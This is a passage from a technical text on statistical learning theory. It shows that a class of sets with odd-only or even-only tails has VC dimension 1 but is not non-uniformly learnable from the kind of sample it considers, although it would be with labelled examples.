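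Finite VC dimension does not guarantee even non-uniform learnability here. Ben-David and colleagues change the tails to $\{a,a+2,a+4,\dots\}$, so that each contains only odd or only even numbers, and this class also has VC dimension 1. Consider two targets that both contain 1 and 2. One also contains all the odd numbers from 3, and the other all the even numbers from 4. If the sample contains only 1s and 2s, the learner must return a set with an odd or an even tail. Any tail contains arbitrarily large numbers that one of the two targets excludes, and $D$ can put probability $\frac12$ on such a number. So at every sample size, at least one of the two targets has a distribution on which the learner's error is at least $\frac12$ with probability close to $\frac12$ or more. There are only two targets, so the learner must fail on at least one of them at infinitely many sample sizes. With ordinary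 labelled examples, the class would be non-uniformly learnable because it is countable.
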